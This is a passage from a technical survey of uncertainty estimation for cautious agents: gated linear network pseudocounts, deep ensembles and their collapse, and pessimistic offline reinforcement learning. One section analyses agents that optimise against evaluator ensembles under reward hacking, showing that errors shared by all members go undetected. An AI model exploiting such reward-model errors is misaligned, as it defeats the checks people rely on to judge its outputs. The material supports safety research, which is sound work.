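Suppose that 110 of the 111 neurons have a count of 400 for some action at t = 1,000, and the last has a count of 4. The ordinary average is 396, which barely reflects the unfamiliar region. The soft minimum is about 46. If the last neuron had a count of zero, the soft minimum would still be about 40, so a single unfamiliar region lowers the pseudocount but can't bring it near zero.

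The pseudocount is also never smaller than the number of past inputs that matched the new one in every region, because every neuron's count includes all of those inputs. It can be much larger, and this is dangerous because an overestimate can make an agent that relies on the pseudocount less cautious than it should be.

### Adding the bonus or subtracting it

The agent of Sezener and colleagues chooses the action with the highest value of

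estimated reward + C · √(ln t / N̂)

where C is a constant that the designers tune. At t = 1,000, ln t is 6.91. An action with a pseudocount of 400 gets a bonus of about 0.13C, and one with a pseudocount of 4 gets about 1.31C. Multiplying the count by 100 thus divides the bonus by 10.

Sezener and colleagues add the bonus so that the agent explores. A cautious agent would subtract it, which gives a lower confidence bound. For example, if C is 0.1, a familiar action might have a pseudocount of 400 and an estimated reward of 0.80, while an unfamiliar one has a pseudocount of 4 and an estimate of 0.90. Adding the bonus gives scores of 0.81 and 1.03, so the agent tries the unfamiliar action. If the agent subtracts the bonus instead, the scores become 0.79 and 0.77, and it chooses the familiar action. At C = 0.03, the value they used for rewards of 0 or 1, even the cautious agent would choose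 the unfamiliar action, which scores 0.86 against 0.80. They selected that constant to earn high rewards through exploration, so it doesn't indicate how large a safety penalty should be.

Subtracting the bonus instead of adding it also means that the theoretical guarantees no longer apply. Sezener and colleagues proved that the agent's estimates converge and that its average loss per step, compared with the best policy its networks can represent, falls to zero. The proof depends on the bonus for a neglected action growing with ln t until the agent tries that action again. If the agent subtracts the term, the penalty on a neglected action grows while its count stays the same. With a count of 4, the penalty rises from 1.31C at step 1,000 to 1.86C at step 1,000,000. A cautious agent that learns as it acts would do better to drop ln t or to ask a mentor for the missing data. In offline reinforcement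 learning, ln t is a constant.

Even with the original sign, the guarantees, which Sezener and colleagues call a "basic sanity check", hold only in the limit of unlimited data. They don't show that the penalty is a ξ-uncertainty quantifier, which must bound the error after a finite amount of data.

The pseudocount responds only to epistemic uncertainty. After 400 tosses of a fair coin, the penalty is small, even though the next toss is still as random as the first.

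### The bandit experiments

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) introduced a benchmark for comparing approximate Bayesian networks on contextual bandits. Most of the methods in it use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible set of value estimates at random and takes the action that looks best under it. The paper points out that uncertainty estimates that converge slowly are hard to use when an agent has to act while it is still learning.

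Sezener and colleagues ran their agent and nine others on seven of the benchmark's ten problems. Four are classification datasets in which the agent earns 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. The other three have continuous rewards, so the agent sorted rewards into eight bins and predicted the bin with a small tree of seven networks per action. Each run lasted at most 5,000 steps, and the scores are averages over 500 random seeds. The table compares the gated linear agent's total rewards with those of two of the other agents. One runs Bayesian linear regression on features from a neural network. The other is an ordinary network that has no uncertainty estimate and nearly always takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

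| Problem | Cases | Actions | Inputs | Gated linear agent | Bayesian regression on features | Network without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,000 | 14 | 94 | 742 | 391 | 598 |
| Census | 2.5 million | 9 | 389 | 2,804 | 2,418 | 2,604 |
| Covertype | 581,000 | 7 | 54 | 2,825 | 2,791 | 2,923 |
| Statlog | 43,500 | 7 | 9 | 4,814 | 4,762 | 4,392 |
| Financial | 3,700 | 8 | 21 | 3,092 | 3,059 | 2,857 |
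| Jester | 19,000 | 8 | 32 | 3,216 | 3,169 | 3,266 |
| Wheel | synthetic | 5 | 2 | 4,308 | 4,285 | 1,863 |

The gated linear agent had the best average rank, 2.29 out of 10. A group of networks trained on different subsets of the data came second with 3.00, and Bayesian regression on neural features came fifth with 4.86. The regression method was close behind the gated linear agent on Statlog, Financial and Wheel, but on Adult it earned little more than 357, the expected total from choosing randomly among 14 actions.

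These results are good evidence that the agent learns quickly, but weaker evidence that its pseudocounts are accurate. The network without uncertainty beat it on Covertype and Jester, so exploration can't have mattered much there. Wheel is the clearest test of exploration, and there the gated linear agent earned more than twice as much as that network. But an agent can explore well with a rough measure of novelty, since a mistake leads to only one poor choice. The short runs also favour fast learners. Sezener and colleagues kept them short because some of the rivals were too slow to run for longer across hundreds of seeds.

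The ranking also depends on settings. Sezener and colleagues tuned their own agent on these problems and used published settings for the rivals, although they report that tuning the rivals further made almost no difference. The later paper on the Gaussian version gives lower totals for the same algorithm on Adult (678) and Covertype (2,715) and higher ones on Statlog (4,863) and Jester (3,298). The lower Covertype total would have placed the algorithm behind Bayesian regression on features.

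### The Gaussian version

To predict quantities directly, Budden, Marblestone and colleagues (2020), in *Gaussian Gated Linear Networks*, replaced each neuron's probability with a normal distribution. The half-spaces and local updates work as before, but the neuron now multiplies its input distributions together, each raised to the power of its weight. The result is another normal distribution:

1/σ² = Σ_i w_i / σ_i²

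μ = σ² · Σ_i w_i μ_i / σ_i²

Suppose one input forecasts a hospital stay of 2 days with a variance of 1, another forecasts 6 days with a variance of 4, and both weights are 1. The neuron forecasts 2.8 days with a variance of 0.8. The variance would be the same if both inputs had forecast 2 days, so disagreement between the inputs doesn't widen the forecast by itself. The neuron can learn smaller weights, and so make wider forecasts, in regions where errors are large, but only if it has training data there. A cautious agent would still need the pseudocount to detect a lack of data.

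Budden and colleagues tested the network on nine small regression datasets, and it had a lower error than three earlier probabilistic methods on seven of them. It did worse at predicting the strength of concrete and much worse at predicting the resistance of yacht hulls, where its error was 3.76 against 1.01 for the best rival. When predicting a robot arm's seven joint torques from 21 inputs, it had a mean squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the best other method. These figures measure the accuracy of the central forecast, and Budden and colleagues did not report whether the predicted intervals had the right coverage.

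Their bandit agent had the best average rank on the three problems with continuous rewards: 2, compared with 4 for Bayesian regression on neural features. This agent combined the counters with an ordinary average instead of a soft minimum, which would give a pseudocount of 396 instead of 46 in the earlier example. Averaging evidently didn't harm exploration, but a cautious agent that used it would barely detect that one of its neurons had received few similar inputs.

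### Inputs unlike the training data

The half-spaces have no outer edge, so an input far from the data can have the same pseudocount as one close to it. Suppose the only input is the dose of a drug, all recorded doses are between 0 and 100 mg, and every boundary falls between 10 and 90 mg. If 40 of the recorded doses were above 90 mg, then a dose of 10,000 mg is on the same side of every boundary as those 40. Its pseudocount is at least 40 and equals that of a 95 mg dose.

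More inputs don't solve the problem. A straight path away from the data crosses each boundary at most once. After the last crossing, it stays in one unbounded region and the pseudocount stops changing. Sezener and colleagues place their boundaries close to the centre of the input range, so many of these regions begin near the middle of the data and contain plenty of training cases. The convergence results don't help, because the theorem about what the networks can learn covers only bounded regions, and the theorem about the bandit agent covers only patterns of regions that occur with positive probability.

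Checking each input against its recorded range would catch the 10,000 mg dose, but not an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values. Suppose a drug's records cover 200 young patients with mild illness and 200 old patients with severe illness, and the agent meets a young patient with severe illness. If each neuron has one boundary that passes through the middle of the data, any half-space that contains the new patient also contains at least one of the recorded groups, so every counter is at least 200 even though the agent has never treated such a patient. Neurons with several half-spaces can form narrower regions that exclude both groups. The agent for binary rewards had eight half-spaces per neuron, but the Gaussian bandit agent had only one.

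The pseudocount also depends on a crude measure of similarity. Veness and colleagues point out that inputs tend to fall in the same regions if they have high cosine similarity, meaning that their lists of numbers (pixel values, for an X-ray) point in nearly the same direction. A small shadow that indicates a rare disease changes few pixels, so the count may stay high. Shifting the whole image sideways changes many pixels and may lower the count, even though the diagnosis is the same.

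Training can't cause feature collapse in a network whose boundaries are fixed, although random boundaries may still fail to separate two inputs. Collapse would become possible if engineers fed the network features from a trained backbone instead of raw inputs.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the regions can separate very different kinds of data. Veness and colleagues trained a gated linear network on eight tasks in sequence, each using images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different way. Ordinary networks forget earlier tasks because new training overwrites their weights. The gated linear network retained them much better, and in a single pass over the data it outperformed a method designed to prevent forgetting. Veness and colleagues attribute this to the tasks activating different weights. If they are right, a digit with newly shuffled pixels should get a low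 pseudocount. But shuffling every pixel is a drastic change, and none of the experiments by Veness, Sezener or Budden and their colleagues measured whether low pseudocounts coincide with large errors.

### The pessimistic-agents project

At AI Safety Camp, where small groups work on research projects, Jamie Bernardi and four others tried to use gated linear networks for caution instead of exploration. They set out to build a practical version of the pessimistic agent for which Cohen and Hutter had proved safety and performance theorems. Michael Cohen mentored the team.

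*How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes an agent that keeps a distribution over the value of each action and acts on a low quantile of it. The spread of the distribution represents the agent's ignorance of that value. The team tested the agent in a small grid world surrounded by cliffs, where stepping over the edge meant a reward of zero forever. The agent never fell, gradually stopped asking its mentor for help, and earned more than the mentor, which moved at random but safely.

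This success did not depend on gated linear networks, because the grid has a finite number of squares and the agent could store its estimates in a table. The team turned to gated linear networks to approximate the low quantile in continuous tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The status table in their code repository, *Pessimistic Agents*, lists the version for finite grids as done and the version for continuous tasks as work in progress. Two other parts, a faithful version of the Bayesian agent and one based on an ordinary deep network, are on hold. The repository therefore contains a proof of concept for acting on a low quantile, but no finished test of whether a gated linear network can approximate that quantile.

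### The largest tasks so far

Census has the most records of any dataset in these experiments, 2.5 million, but the bandit agent used only 5,000 of them in each run. The tasks with the largest inputs use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. Veness and colleagues reached 98% accuracy on MNIST after a single pass through the training images. They also used 784 networks, one per pixel, to model the probability of whole images, with results close to the best of the time. Budden and colleagues trained a Gaussian network to remove noise from the digits, then had it fill in hidden patches, a task not included in its training.

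These experiments are small compared with current image and language models. They include no colour photographs, long texts or agents that plan over many steps, so they don't show whether pseudocounts would work there. There is reason to doubt it, because success in those domains has depended on learned features, which this architecture lacks. This doubt is based on the design rather than on a failed experiment. By contrast, the overcounting of distant inputs and unfamiliar combinations follows from the geometry of the half-spaces and already occurs with one or two inputs.

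## Deep ensembles: measuring disagreement between trained networks

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same data. If the networks give different answers, the data did not determine the answer, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The method works with almost any architecture. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights and are harder to train.

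### The algorithm

An engineer makes M copies of a network, usually five, and gives each copy different random starting weights. Each copy trains on the whole dataset, in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule such as log loss. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the copies' probabilities:

p̄(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y|x)

Many older ensemble methods trained each member on a random resample of the data instead of the full dataset. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that neural networks performed worse when trained this way.

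To predict a quantity, each network outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The ensemble predicts the average mean μ̄, and its variance has two parts:

variance = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)²

The average of the networks' own variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means estimates epistemic uncertainty. If three networks put an action's payoff at 4, 6 and 8, each with a variance of 4, the ensemble predicts 6 with a variance of 4 + 2.67 = 6.67. A cautious agent can score the action by a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the epistemic standard deviation, 1.63, from the predicted payoff. With a multiplier of 2, the action scores 2.7 instead of 6. Developers apply such penalties in offline reinforcement learning and to reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an output.

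### Separating disagreement from chance

For probabilities, the entropy decomposition from the first section separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The term I is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and it measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose three networks give an X-ray a 90%, 90% and 10% chance of showing pneumonia. Their average is 63%, which has an entropy of 0.95 bits. Each network's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.48. If all three networks had said 63%, the average and its entropy would be the same, but the disagreement would be zero.

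The estimate is rough when the ensemble is small. If one random start in ten leads to a different answer, an ensemble of five misses that answer 59% of the time. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, add that the averaged prediction may resemble no member's, as with the 63% above. An alternative is to compare the members directly, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs:

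EPKL = 1/(M(M − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} Σ_y p_i(y) log₂ (p_i(y) / p_j(y))

This gives 1.69 bits for the three networks that disagree and zero for the three that agree. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the ensemble's size, from 20 for five members to 90 for ten. Gillis and colleagues propose a score that takes less computation. It compares the gap between the two leading answers with how much the members differ on those answers.

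### Why random starts lead to different functions

A network's training loss has many separate low regions, called basins. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), training with different starting weights and data orders reliably leads to different basins.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether networks in different basins also compute different functions. The weights of two networks trained from different starts were almost uncorrelated. This is weak evidence of different functions, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its output. Fort and colleagues therefore also measured how often two networks gave the same image different labels. Networks from separate starts disagreed far more than successive snapshots of one training run. They also disagreed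 more, at similar accuracy, than variants made by randomly altering one finished network. The gap widened with harder datasets and more powerful networks.

With some architectures, ensemble members differ much less. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that process data arranged as a graph, such as readings from linked traffic sensors. The members started independently but converged to very similar predictions. Even under covariate shift, where errors grew, the ensemble improved log loss by less than 3%.

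### Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

Training pushes the members to agree on the training cases, but the loss doesn't reward them for differing on other inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement is measured without comparing the new input to the training inputs. If the members have learned similar functions, the estimated uncertainty is low even when their shared answer is wrong.

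Young worked out where the disagreement comes from in a linear model with more weights than training cases. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover. In every other direction, the random starting weights survive. If these have a standard deviation of α, the members' variance at an input x is

α² · ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies outside the training directions. For example, suppose no patient in the data received a certain drug. Training never changes the weight on its dose, so for an otherwise familiar patient who receives 10 mg, the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 10α.

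The ensemble therefore disagrees on the right inputs, but the size of the disagreement depends on α, the scale of the initial weights. A Bayesian who gave each weight a prior standard deviation of τ would calculate a variance of τ²‖Px‖², which the ensemble matches only if α equals τ. If an engineer makes the initial weights a tenth as large, perhaps to stabilize training, the agent's penalty for an untried drug also falls to a tenth.

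Disagreement can also vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains. The unidentified biased coin from the first section lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Networks that train on many such coins, with no way to tell the two kinds apart, all learn to forecast 50%, because this minimizes their log loss. They then agree, although 0.53 bits of the uncertainty are epistemic. In an experiment with these probabilities, Young found that the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training. This result applies when the training objective has a single best solution that every network can reach. Young considers the linear example closer to the usual deep ensemble, which trains once on one fixed dataset.

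### Ensembles compared with one larger network

Modern networks are usually overparameterized: they have enough weights to fit every training case exactly. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, analysed ensembles of a simplified model of this kind. Each member computes more random features of the input than there are training cases, and training adjusts only the weights that combine these features. Dern and colleagues proved that an infinite ensemble of these models makes exactly the same predictions as one model with infinitely many features. With a small penalty on large weights, the two sets of predictions differ only slightly.

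The reason is that each member's prediction equals the infinite model's prediction plus an error that averages to zero over the random features. An ensemble's variance therefore measures how far a member typically is from the infinite model:

Var[h(x)] = E[(h(x) − h_∞(x))²]

Disagreement between the networks shows how much the prediction would change with a larger network. A cautious agent instead needs to know how much it would change with more data.

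The two questions have related answers under a strong assumption. If the features behave like independent Gaussian variables once their average correlations are removed, the variance becomes

Var[h(x)] = r²(x) · ‖h_∞‖² / (D − N − 1)

Here r²(x) is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model, and ‖h_∞‖² measures the complexity of the fitted function. The ensemble then ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the Bayesian model would, but the scale of its variance still depends on the model's size. With 6 training cases, going from 200 features to 400 halves the variance without any new data.

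Features in real networks violate the assumption. A common type of hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. Its outputs on enough training cases determine its weights, and therefore its output on any new case, so no independent randomness remains. When Dern and colleagues simulated such features, the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's.

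They also compared real neural networks on 12,000 records of California house prices. Ensembles had about the same test error as single networks with the same total number of weights. This comparison tested the claim about accuracy, while an earlier study had tested the claim about uncertainty.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on corrupted or newly collected images of the same classes. The members disagreed more on these shifted images than on familiar ones, as the usual account of ensembles predicts. But disagreement was almost the same on familiar and shifted images when the members' average individual uncertainty was equal, with differences of a few percent at most or too small to be statistically significant. Shifted images mainly made each network less sure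 individually, and disagreement rose with that uncertainty.

In a second test, an ensemble of four networks and a single network four times as wide were almost equally accurate. The wider network also tended to do better on the images where averaging the four networks helped most, which fits the later theory.

For a classifier, a larger single network may provide much of what an ensemble does. However, the result covers only shifted versions of known classes, not unknown classes. In an earlier test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters. The ensemble's total uncertainty about the letters rose as the researchers added networks, though the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. The argument for a single network is also weaker for an agent that predicts payoffs. A network that outputs one number for each action gives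 no measure of its uncertainty, so disagreement between networks may be the only signal available.

### The collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models

If variance falls as networks grow, ensembles of very large networks may show almost no epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and explains it using an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles.

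Suppose two thirds of random starts produce a network that forecasts 90% and one third produce one that forecasts 10%. The disagreement between single networks is 0.48 bits, as in the X-ray example. If we put the networks into groups of 100 and treat each group's average as one prediction, almost every group forecasts about 63%, and the disagreement between groups is only about 0.004 bits. The rest of the disagreement is within the groups, and a measure computed only from the averages misses it.

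Kirsch confirmed the effect with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Arranging them in larger groups reduced the measured disagreement on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. Disagreement also became slightly less reliable for separating these photographs from familiar images.

Kirsch also suggests, more speculatively, that a single large network acts as an implicit ensemble. Its wide layers combine many units, whose differences may cancel out before reaching the output. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied the width of their layers. Wider networks were about as accurate as narrower ones but disagreed less, both on digits and on pictures of clothing. Yet their disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better. However, Kirsch cites an earlier study of CIFAR-10 in which detection of unfamiliar inputs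 became significantly worse as networks grew.

So an ensemble's uncertainty estimates can shrink sharply while still ranking inputs in the same order. The shrinkage would still matter for a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the estimate from the mean prediction. If developers choose the multiple with a small model and then switch to a larger one whose estimates are smaller, the agent becomes less cautious even if its predictions are no more accurate.

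Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement. In one experiment, Kirsch searched a single wide network for ten overlapping sub-networks that classified digits well but differed as much as possible. Their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks. In another, Kirsch took large pretrained image classifiers and removed the step that averages information across the picture, so that each region made its own prediction. For some of these models, disagreement between regions was better than the original model's entropy at identifying images to reject, but calibration was worse. Kirsch calls the results mixed and says they do not prove that implicit ensembling is the cause. The experiments covered only image models, so they do not show how strong the effect is in large language models.

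### Cost and shared backbones

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation and storage of one. Running the networks in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Extra networks also help less as the ensemble grows. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

Engineers can reduce the computation an ensemble needs by training one network to imitate its average prediction, but this discards the disagreement between members. They can also collect all the members from a single training run. After the network converges to one minimum of the loss, they save a copy, raise the learning rate to move the network away from that minimum, and let it converge again.

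A last-layer ensemble needs even less compute. It trains several final layers, or heads, on the features of one backbone, so a prediction needs only one pass through the backbone. However, the heads tend to learn the same function. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, attribute this to the training signal that the heads share through the backbone. Even with a fixed backbone, starting linear heads from different random weights does little to make them differ, because their log loss is convex and training moves them all towards the same solution.

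One remedy penalizes heads for having similar weights. On two image backbones, this penalty raised a measure of weight diversity from about 0.04 to more than 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 1. But different weights can produce the same predictions, especially if a later layer undoes the difference. In a test on handwritten digits with two-layer heads, the diversity of the heads' outputs was 0.015 both with and without the penalty.

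Gillis, Spadon and colleagues therefore penalize similar outputs directly. Each head first computes a small list of numbers z from the backbone's features and then makes its prediction from z. Training adds the following penalty to the loss:

Ω = (1/KD) · ‖(1/N) ZᵀZ − I‖²

Each of the K heads outputs D numbers. The matrix Z holds all of these numbers for N training cases, centred on zero. The penalty is smallest when every number has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. In the test on digits, the penalty raised output diversity from 0.015 to 0.520.

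The next table shows a harder test, in which networks learned five of CIFAR-10's classes. Images from the other five classes were the similar unfamiliar images, and photographs of house numbers were the very different ones. Every ensemble had ten members. Detection scores are AUROCs, based on disagreement for the ensembles and on the top probability for the single network.

| Method | Variance between members (× 10⁻³) | Calibration error (ECE) | Detecting similar images | Detecting very different images |
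|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.119 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Heads with dissimilar weights | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Heads with dissimilar outputs | 9.3 | 0.090 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 0.035 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The output penalty restored much of the variance and improved calibration, but detection got worse. More disagreement helps an agent only if it occurs on the right inputs. With a stronger backbone trained on all ten classes, the output penalty gave better detection than the weight penalty, scoring 0.858 against 0.843 for similar images and 0.912 against 0.892 for very different ones. A simple measure of distance to the training features still did better, at 0.887 and 0.934. Making the penalty too strong worsened detection again. No penalty on the heads can repair feature collapse, because the heads never receive the information the backbone discarded.

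Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a related failure in a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. A fixed image encoder turned camera frames into features, and three separately trained networks predicted the next features from the last three frames and the robot's action. On the floor used in training, disagreement ranked one-step errors fairly well (rank correlation 0.56), but the correlation fell to 0.22 when the networks predicted 15 steps ahead from their own earlier predictions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for five networks. Disagreement correlated with errors at 0.678 in situations close to the training data, but at only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random.

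When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm that went off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level.

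A separate classifier could detect the slippery floor from the features with an AUROC of 0.77, but the prediction networks made almost no use of the block's motion. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all sign of movement, changed their errors by less than 3%. In training, the block had moved only while the robot pushed it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict what came next.

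Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because its members would all ignore the same evidence. They suggest using networks that infer properties such as friction from recent motion. Prediction error did reveal the slippery floor, where it roughly doubled, but a robot can measure this error only after acting. The study covers one task and three lightly trained networks, though a fully trained public version of the model also ignored the block's motion.

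## What happens when an agent optimises against an ensemble

Most tests of uncertainty estimates use inputs chosen by someone else, but an agent chooses its own, and because of the optimizer's curse it tends to pick actions whose value its networks overestimate. Subtracting the networks' disagreement from each action's average score steers the agent away from actions that only some of the networks overestimate. It doesn't help with actions that all of them overestimate equally, because there is no disagreement to subtract.

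### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of each ensemble member j into a part c that all members share and a part u_j of its own:

e_j = c + u_j

Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The shared part then has variance ρσ², and each member's own part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging J members shrinks only the second part:

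variance of the mean's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / J

Disagreement reflects only the second part too, because c moves every member's score by the same amount:

expected variance between members = (1 − ρ)σ²

Take five members with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The error of their mean has a variance of 0.92, or a standard deviation of 0.96. The variance between members is 0.1, so their spread is about 0.32, and the agent sees a third of its true uncertainty. (This spread uses J − 1 as the divisor. Dividing by J, as in the previous section, gives 0.28.)

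| Correlation between errors | Spread between members | Error of the mean, 5 members | Error of the mean, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

When the members' errors are independent, their spread is more than twice the error of a five-member mean, so an agent that subtracts the spread is more cautious than it needs to be. Adding 95 members barely reduces the error of the mean if the correlation between errors is 0.9.

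Tripling the penalty would make it the right size on average, but it still wouldn't be larger for actions with larger shared errors. If the shared part of the error is independent of the members' own parts, the members disagree no more about those actions than about any others. Afrin and Shihab also proved that the shared error cannot be determined from the scores alone. If the true quality of some responses were higher by an amount h, and every member's error on them were lower by h, the members would give the same scores. Estimating the shared error therefore requires outside evidence of quality, such as a person's verdict.

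The overestimate grows as the agent searches over more candidates. Suppose an agent uses the five members above to compare candidates that are all equally good, and the members' errors are normally distributed. The ensemble's mean score for the winner is typically too high by 1.5 with 10 candidates and by 3.1 with 1,000. The spread on the winner is still about 0.32, so subtracting twice the spread lowers the score by only about 0.6. Afrin and Shihab give a general limit of √(2v ln K) on the expected overestimate for K candidates, apart from any constant offset. The limit holds if extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. For normal errors, v is the variance of the mean's error, which adding members cannot reduce below ρσ².

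### Disagreement between world models

In one approach to offline reinforcement learning, the agent uses recorded experience to train a world model that predicts the next state and reward, then practises inside that model. The policy may learn to exploit places where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. To prevent this, designers train several models and replace each predicted reward with a lower confidence bound, which is the prediction minus a penalty based on the models' uncertainty.

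Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six measures of this uncertainty in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The MOPO algorithm uses the largest variance that any member predicts, and the MOReL algorithm uses the largest difference between two members' predictions. The standard deviation of the combined ensemble forecast, which includes the members' own variances and their disagreement, was generally the best at ranking predictions by their true error.

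Optimizing against an ensemble can make its disagreement a worse guide to error, but does not always. In a test without optimization, models were trained on recordings of one policy and tested on recordings of other policies. The rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and its true error was 0.82 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and 0.79 for Hopper, a one-legged jumper. In a second test, policies were trained inside the models without a penalty, and the five whose predicted rewards most exceeded their real ones had their actions replayed in the real simulator. The correlation fell to 0.61 for HalfCheetah but stayed at 0.79 for Hopper.

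The penalties helped considerably once they were well chosen. On 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, MOPO averaged 34.2. Lu and colleagues raised this to 65.2 by tuning the type and weight of the penalty, the number of models and the length of the imagined runs separately for each dataset. The tuned ensembles had 6 to 13 models. A single setting for all 12 datasets scored 49.0, which is a fairer guide to what an agent could achieve without trial runs for tuning.

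The tuned method scored 50.6 on recordings of an expert using a robotic hand to turn a pen. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions outside the data without estimating uncertainty, scored 107.0. Lu and colleagues suspect that their world models failed to capture the task's rare rewards.

### The minimum over many value networks

Other agents do without a world model and apply the ensemble to value estimates. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021), the agent trains N value networks and trusts the most pessimistic one. Leaving aside a term that keeps the policy varied, every network learns to predict the same target:

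y = r + γ · min_j Q_j(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action the policy would take there, and γ the discount factor. The policy also uses the minimum to choose its actions.

Taking the minimum of the networks' estimates amounts to using a lower confidence bound. If the estimates are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is m − c_N·σ, where N is the number of networks. The multiplier c_N is the same for every action, and is 0.56 for two networks, 1.54 for ten and 3.04 for 500. *UNIQ* notes that it grows roughly as √(2 ln N). Adding networks is therefore an inefficient way to raise it.

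An and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets from three simulated robots. With the usual two networks, the average score was 16.2, far below the 49.9 for an agent that only imitated the data. With more networks, the average rose to 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL. But some of the Hopper datasets required 200 to 500 networks.

An and colleagues traced this requirement to networks whose estimates changed in the same way as the action changed. Suppose all the networks agree about a recorded action a, and the agent considers moving a short distance k from it in direction w. The variance between the networks at the new action is approximately

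k² · wᵀ Var(∇_a Q_j) w

where ∇_a Q_j describes how network j's estimate changes with each component of the action. If all the networks have the same slope in direction w, the variance stays near zero, and the agent can move that way without a penalty, even if the slope is wrong.

Their remedy adds a training penalty for similar slopes. It scored 85.2 on the same datasets and needed fewer than 50 networks for Hopper. The score rose much more, from 9.5 to 52.1, on a small dataset of 5,000 steps in which people used a robotic hand to align a pen. On the task of moving a ball to a new place, both versions and the rival methods scored about zero.

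The slope penalty makes the networks disagree near the data, but it does not adjust the disagreement to match the actual error. Good scores on these benchmarks may not require a large ensemble. *UNIQ* cites a carefully tuned method with two value networks that matches or outperforms the diversified ensemble.

### Why members need their own training targets

Training every member of an ensemble on the same pessimistic target can make an agent optimistic. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proves that this can happen with very wide networks when the target is the mean of the ensemble's estimates minus one standard deviation. It happens because networks generalize across actions, so lowering the target for one action can raise a network's estimate for another.

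Suppose that lowering the target for action B by 1 raises the estimate for action A by 0.5, and that the networks have a spread of 1 on B and 0.2 on A. If all the networks train on a shared pessimistic target, B's target falls by 1 and A's estimate rises by 0.5. Subtracting A's spread of 0.2 still leaves A 0.3 higher than it would have been with no pessimism. If each network instead trains on its own target, the uncertainty about B carries over into the spread on A. When the two sources of uncertainty are uncorrelated, that spread is √(0.2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.54, and subtracting it can only lower A's score.

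Ghasemipour and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,000 randomly generated toy problems with linear value functions. In 221 of them, the shared target gave at least one action a bonus instead of a penalty.

In their own algorithm, MSG, each network's target uses only that network's estimate:

y_j = r + γ · Q_j(s′, a′)

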